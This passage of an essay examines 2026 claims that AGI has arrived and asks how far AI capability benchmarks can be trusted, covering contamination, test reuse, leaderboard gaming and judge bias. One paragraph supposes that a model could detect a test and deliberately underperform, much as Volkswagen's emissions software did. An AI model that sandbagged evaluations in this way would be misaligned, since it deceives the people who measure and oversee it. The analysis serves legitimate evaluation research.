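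The published terms replace a disputed threshold with dates and a sum of money. They also let OpenAI talk about AGI with fewer contractual consequences. Under the October deal, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and could have ended the payments. When the company began speaking of an "AGI era" in September 2026, neither the licence nor the payments depended on whether it was right.

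### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In an interview, he suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

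Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang promised 400,000 more in his post. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

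Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that the March claim was based on the popularity of AI agents. If AGI arrived in March, Astra can't have brought it in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the word.

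Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He is right about the definitions. AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, found that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong, but nobody can check his claim without a definition.

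The society therefore checked Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed, including Turing's imitation game, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, studying at a university and holding ordinary jobs. For some of these, such as the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

In the scores OpenAI had published, Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, but 57.9% on a test of command-line work and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Averaging the scores would make Astra look fairly strong in every area, while taking the lowest would make it look weak, so the choice between the two methods affects Astra's verdict, as it did GPT-5's.

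The society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. In the same week, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra only put the proof into a form that a computer could check. This is close to one of the Marcus-Brundage tasks, so it counts in Astra's favour, but the discovery is evidence about the other model.

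*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' argument that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Markets barely reacted to Huang's post. This suggests that investors didn't expect explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out AGI, which might not cause such growth. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't predict how much work AI will automate.

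### Has it arrived?

The best argument that AGI is here separates how general a system is from how good it is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes it in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they could attempt almost anything people could put into words. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. On this view, Huang was right that AGI had arrived but wrong about the date, because it came years before Astra.

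Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes a similar position. It dismisses Huang's post as closer to marketing than measurement, but also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote the ten-area scorecard, yet he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

That is only half fair. Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra, because the bet was older than the model. Some of the tasks go back to a bet he offered Elon Musk in 2023. His general definition has also stayed the same since then. It requires a flexible, general intelligence at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a person's. But Forrester is right that a threshold that includes Nobel-worthy work is too high for this definition.

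Most people who deny that AGI has arrived set a higher standard of competence or have a different idea of how a general system should learn. Todd's practical test in *Do we already have AGI?* is whether employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. He thought AI clearly failed this test when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, several months before Astra. Some people reply that the models are intelligent enough and lack only the right software around them. Todd answers that building this software is a large part of the work, and that AGI hasn't arrived if the system still has to be built.

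Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, instead of needing the whole internet. Like Chollet, Bach judges a system by how efficiently it learns, but his standard may require more than human intelligence. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas could accept everything Bach and Goertzel say about the models and still call them AGI, so the dispute is largely about what the term means.

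Some people conclude that the term AGI isn't worth keeping. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans, because different problems require different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly. According to Newsio (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 because companies and individuals define it differently, though OpenAI used the term to launch a product thirteen months later.

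AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* makes a different objection. It argues that crossing even an agreed threshold would not suddenly change what AI systems can do or how they affect the world, so a company's declaration would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. This seems right in general, but OpenAI's old contract was an exception because it tied money to a declaration.

### Does it matter where the border is?

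The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended the vague term "AGI" by comparing it to driving towards a region with disputed borders. Someone driving from Madrid to Central Europe has to head north-east whether the map puts the region's western edge at the Rhine or further east, so the dispute matters only as she gets close.

This is a good reason to think a term can be useful without a sharp border. In 2005, people could sensibly ask whether AGI was possible, or what research might lead to it, without agreeing on a threshold. Vague words also have clear cases. Nearly any definition of Central Europe includes Prague and excludes Madrid. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not an AGI, and a machine that passed every serious test would be one, however people settled the cases in between.

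But the comparison supports today's sceptic, because the driver is no longer far away. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, likewise thinks the term was useful from a distance. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and says the best systems are now inside it, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others'. When Huang says AGI has arrived and Marcus says it hasn't, they are like two passengers at the Rhine arguing about whether they are in Central Europe. Closer observation of the systems won't settle the disagreement, because it is about where the boundary lies.

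The comparison also assumes that every version of AGI lies in the same direction. Toner argues that this would have been roughly true if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, but its abilities are very uneven. A company that wants to automate office work, a researcher who wants a machine to learn from as little experience as a child does, and an engineer who wants a robot to cook in any kitchen may need to solve quite different problems. All three might say that they are working towards AGI, though their work could diverge long before any of them reaches it.

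Irving's comparison therefore rebuts the claim that the term never meant anything, but not the claim that it can't settle whether Astra qualifies. Astra probably meets a definition that requires only breadth, but nobody has shown that it meets one that requires human reliability in almost every job. "AGI has arrived" is too vague to be simply true or false until the speaker says which definition they mean.

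Toner recommends naming the specific change that matters, such as AI that can do AI research without people, or that is as adaptable as a person. These descriptions have borderline cases too, since a laboratory might automate nearly all of its research and still employ a few people to choose the questions. But someone who disputed that the laboratory had reached the milestone could point to the work those people still did.

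## Where these histories do not apply to capability benchmarks

Someone who takes Toner's advice and names a specific milestone, such as AI that can do AI research without people, still has to measure whether AI has reached it. The Turing tests, the Texas exams and the emissions tests on Volkswagen diesels failed as measures for particular reasons, and some of those reasons apply only partly, or not at all, to benchmarks of what an AI system can do. Their failures therefore don't show that every measure will fail once people care about the result.

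### Judges and proof checkers

A judge in a Turing test relies on impressions, which is why a persona could double GPT-4.5's win rate and ELIZA could do about as well as GPT-4o. A persona doesn't help on a maths benchmark that compares the model's final number with the right one.

Proofs allow an even stricter check. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. If any step doesn't, the program rejects the proof, however well written it is. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, so judging its correctness didn't depend on whether anyone found it convincing.

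A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "whole numbers" instead of "primes". A model can prove that in one line, and the checker will rightly accept it. Such a mistake is more likely to go unnoticed in a benchmark with hundreds of statements that hardly anyone has read than in a famous conjecture, whose statement many mathematicians will read.

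Most benchmarks also use weaker checks than Lean. The hidden tests in SWE-Bench Pro, for example, accepted some incomplete repairs. With an automatic check, a model can't pass by charming a judge, but it can still exploit gaps in the rules. These gaps are easier to deal with than a judge's preference for slang, because engineers can inspect and correct a faulty test.

### Ten years with the same photographs

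Texas wrote new exam questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones, so teachers learned what to expect. AI researchers have reused tests far more freely, tuning image-recognition systems for nearly a decade against the same test photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Machine-learning researchers put those photographs on the internet, although statisticians would have kept them secret, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

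Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured the damage in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making a new test. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs of a similar age from the same website and paying online workers to check the labels. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

A drop like this has three possible parts:

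drop = effect of tuning to the old images + difference in difficulty + luck in drawing the new images.

Luck could move a score by only about one point on a test of this size. To separate the other two parts, the researchers compared older and newer models. Newer models were the product of more years of tuning, so if tuning explained the drop, they should have lost the most. They actually lost slightly less. The results fit the line

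new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%. The better model's lead would grow from 20 points to about 22. The ranking of the models tested hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest new images, the scores were almost identical to the old ones. The new images were therefore probably a little harder, despite the researchers' efforts to match them to the old ones.

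Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of difficulty by using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which usually splits each test at random. Contestants see their scores on one part during the competition, but their scores on the other part stay secret until the end and decide the winner. Contestants who had tuned to the visible part should have done worse on the secret one. There was little sign of this, and even among the best entries the drop was typically below one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had very small tests or splits that weren't random.

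In theory, reusing a test set could have done much more harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the rough size of the error when researchers try *k* models on *n* questions. If they choose the models without looking at earlier results, the error is about √(log *k* / *n*). If they use the results to decide which models to combine, it can reach √(*k*/*n*). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, that is about 3 points in the first case and 32 in the second. In practice, the error seems to have stayed far below the second figure, perhaps because the models were so alike that testing another revealed little more about the questions.

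These findings are reassuring about rankings but not about pass marks. If the pass mark for recognising objects had been 80% on ImageNet, the best model would have passed on the old photographs and failed on the new ones, even though there had been little gaming.

Rankings of language models have held up less consistently than those of ImageNet models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions in six benchmarks lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their order. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, however, ERNIE fell from first to last of four models once its leaked questions counted as wrong. ImageNet researchers knew which photographs their systems had trained on, but outsiders rarely know what text a language model was trained on. Still, contamination on this scale isn't inevitable, since two of the other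 models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points.

Language models also compete on many criteria at once, which may make reusing a benchmark more harmful. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had suggested that reuse does little harm because researchers mostly respond to clear new records, which are rare. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that this protection weakens when there are many ways to be best. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 10% on maths, a second scores 60% on both, and a third scores 10% on coding and 90% on maths. The first is best for a programmer, the third for a mathematician, and the second for someone who cares equally about both. All three set records by some weighting of the two scores, and every record reveals a little about the hidden questions.

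Allouah and Duchi work out how large a test must be to stay reliable. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from a thousand submissions to a million roughly doubles it. If the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, in which case the same increase multiplies it by about 32.

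Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real sets of language-model results. Their program generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, submitted them all, and combined them according to the leaderboard's feedback, without improving either model. With task-by-task feedback, the combined rule came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the leaderboard showed only overall records. The attack took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark. They leave open how often ordinary development has a similar effect.

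### Practice that teaches

Texas teachers had a fixed number of lessons, so more time on tested topics meant less on everything else. A developer also has a limited budget, but can buy more computing power and train a model on problems from a whole subject. People learn mathematics in roughly the same way, by practising problems, so a score that rises after a lot of this training may reflect real learning.

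Scores on hard benchmarks have risen. On the maths benchmark FrontierMath, the best score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, 24% afterwards, and 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports a best score of 94% by September 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues released the benchmark in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools in November 2026.

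Leaked answers could produce such a rise, and OpenAI did have most of FrontierMath's answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about it. In a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI says it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

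Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept a verbal agreement, but they can calculate how high a model could score by memorising solutions. A model that had memorised 250 of the 300 solutions would score 83%, and would have to solve 32 of the other 50 problems to reach 94%. Rivals' scores are better evidence, because Epoch AI could not share the problems with them without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI reported in the final version of its launch post for Astra that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 83% on FrontierMath.

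The best evidence comes from previously unsolved problems, because their answers could not have leaked. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* on LessWrong counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

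A valid proof of a hard theorem shows that the ability exists, even though companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they fail. Publishing only the top score among 27 equally good chatbots can make a lucky one look better than it is, but luck won't produce a valid proof. Without the failures, readers can't tell how reliable the ability is. Some of the proofs also came from models that customers can't use.

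Success at proving theorems doesn't settle what the rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam mean. The exam also covers subjects such as history, which a model doesn't learn by proving theorems, and a model with a search tool might find some of the answers online. The case that practice has created real ability is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for the exam's other subjects.

### Comparing many benchmarks

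England judged its emergency departments largely by one percentage, but AI researchers have dozens of benchmarks. If a company games one of them, researchers may be able to tell from its scores on the others.

This works only if ungamed scores tend to rise and fall together, and they do. In the data Zhu analysed, every pair of the twelve benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test results more than a century ago and explained it by a common factor, an underlying quantity that affects every score.

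Researchers find such factors by measuring how much of the variation in the scores each one could account for. Zhu's twelve benchmarks contribute one unit of variation each. The largest factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79%, and the next for 0.91. Random numbers in a table of the same size could produce a second factor as large as 1.57, so Zhu counted only the first as real.

These figures also explain why Zhu's two checks gave different results for the benchmarks that imitate paid work. To pass the first check as a separate ability, working skill had to produce a factor larger than 1.57, while the prediction check required only a reliable improvement. One overall index explained 77% of the differences between models on the work benchmarks, and several factors explained 81%, a gain that is probably real but too small to pass the first check. Someone choosing a model could therefore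 get most of the twelve benchmarks' information from one index, and a little more from the separate scores.

The common factor might reflect differences in drilling rather than ability, though. Such differences may be why maths and reading results matched so closely in the Texas schools that Klein and colleagues studied. Companies that tune their models to every popular benchmark could create the same pattern. Zhu found that the factor closely tracks a model's release date, which fits both explanations, because newer models are probably more able but have also had more chances to be trained on the tests.

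Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, provide a way to choose between them. They gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks, then ranked the models on each one. The average agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, whereas it should have fallen if unequal practice had caused the agreement. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the practice and 88% afterwards. A single factor then accounted for 86% of the variation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two maths benchmarks from a method that needs no training examples.

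So the common factor probably reflects a real difference between models, which unequal preparation partly hides. The 61 models were fairly small, though, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the shared format may account for some of the agreement. Extra practice also doesn't erase leaked answers a model has already learned. Comparing benchmarks is a good way to catch a company that games one of them, but not one that trains on them all.

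### Testing the same model twice

Texas couldn't give a new exam to pupils as they had been five years earlier, so Haney had to compare different groups of students. Baughan and Sexton tested the same learner drivers twice, but each learner could practise or lose confidence between tests.

A language model doesn't change between tests unless its developer updates it, and it retains nothing from the first test unless the testers allow it. Researchers can therefore run old and new questions on the same day, with the same harness, and attribute any large difference in scores to the questions. They did this with GSM1k and with the altered programming tasks on which two models lost 13 and 16 points.

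Sarma and colleagues want this kind of testing to become routine. They suggest benchmarks that add new questions every month, software that writes questions during the test, and held-out sets that only a few people can see. They also want the work funded outside the companies that build the leading models.

A new test is less informative about gaming when its difficulty differs from the old one's. The new ImageNet photographs were harder even though the researchers followed the original method, and someone who saw only one model's 11-point drop could easily have blamed gaming. Testing several models helps separate the two explanations. If most of them lose about 10 points on a new test and one loses 25, the new questions are probably harder for every model, and the old score of the one that lost 25 was probably inflated.

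Companies can also make retesting impossible by withdrawing a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen ran their longer games. Testers have to send their questions to the developer if a model runs only on the developer's computers, so a secret test becomes less secret each time they use it.

### Scores that are too low

Test drilling in Texas schools, Volkswagen's emissions software and old IQ norms all made results look too good. AI benchmarks can also make a model look less capable than it is. Astra, for example, scored 36 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness than with the adapter. Faulty tests can fail correct code, and a model that has rarely seen multiple-choice questions may know more than its score reflects.

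A failure is often weaker evidence about ability than a success. A student who solves an unfamiliar equation can almost certainly solve others like it, but one who hands in a blank page may have had a broken pen. When a model fails, testers need to check the test harness and the instructions before concluding that it lacks the ability.

A model might also score below its ability because its developer trained it to give short answers, or because the testers ran it at a low level of effort. In principle, it could detect a test and underperform, somewhat as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests. Developers may also come to prefer low scores if high ones would bring new legal duties, as they might under the European Union's AI Act. A defendant who could avoid execution with an IQ below about 70 has a similar reason to do badly on an IQ test.

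Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when they affect different models. If leaked questions raise one model's score by 10 points and a poor harness lowers another's by 10, the difference between the two scores is off by 20 points. A low score from a poor harness can still be the right one for a customer who will use that harness. Zhang and colleagues recommend their equal-practice method for judging what a model could learn to do, but accept that ordinary testing is useful for judging how it performs as released.

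### Marketing, matters of taste and usefulness

None of these differences removes the commercial pressure on scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay mentions technology executives who quote their company's MMLU result to shareholders. Campbell's law applies here much as it does to schools and police forces, because an answer key doesn't stop a company from choosing which benchmark results to publish, which harness to use and which of several runs to report. The scores in a launch post are best read as a company's account of its own performance, which may be true but leave out unfavourable results.

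Benchmarks without an answer key also have the problem of the judge. People disagree about which of two essays is better or whether advice was tactful, and a model can win votes with a pleasant style. Developers increasingly use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of this bias by comparing the judge model's verdicts with a small number of human ones. But the institute's essay warns that when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts. A team with 500 human verdicts would do no better by adding a model judge than by collecting another 500.

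A valid score may also be a poor guide to whether a system is useful. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on tasks people might use them for. A model typically moved six or seven places, and the top three on one list were rarely the top three on the other. Some of the models were from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones might behave differently.

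The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a gap at a later stage, between work done and finished products. In their study, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads didn't rise to match the increase in coding either.

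The models may nonetheless have been good at coding. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding may just leave more work waiting at those stages. A manager who expected a doubled coding score to mean twice as many products would therefore be disappointed, even if the benchmark measured coding perfectly.

### The cost of too much doubt

Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts suggests that it would have been a mistake to ignore scores altogether because they can mislead. Almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months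 would have done fairly well.

Todd was also too cautious. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Subtracting 16 points for possible gaming, which is in line with the drop on the altered programming tasks, still leaves 78%. Dismissing the score would have meant missing most of the progress.

Todd also looked at revenue, which avoids the circularity of defending benchmark scores only with forecasts of benchmark scores. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, since companies differ in how they count sales made through partners. Still, customers would have been less likely to pay for the systems if only the scores had improved.

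Underestimating AI can be harmful. A hospital that doesn't expect AI to be good at hacking may put off repairing its software until someone has broken in.

Some forecasters did much better than Todd's title suggests. In the survey Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecasters expected 62% and the best system scored 82%.
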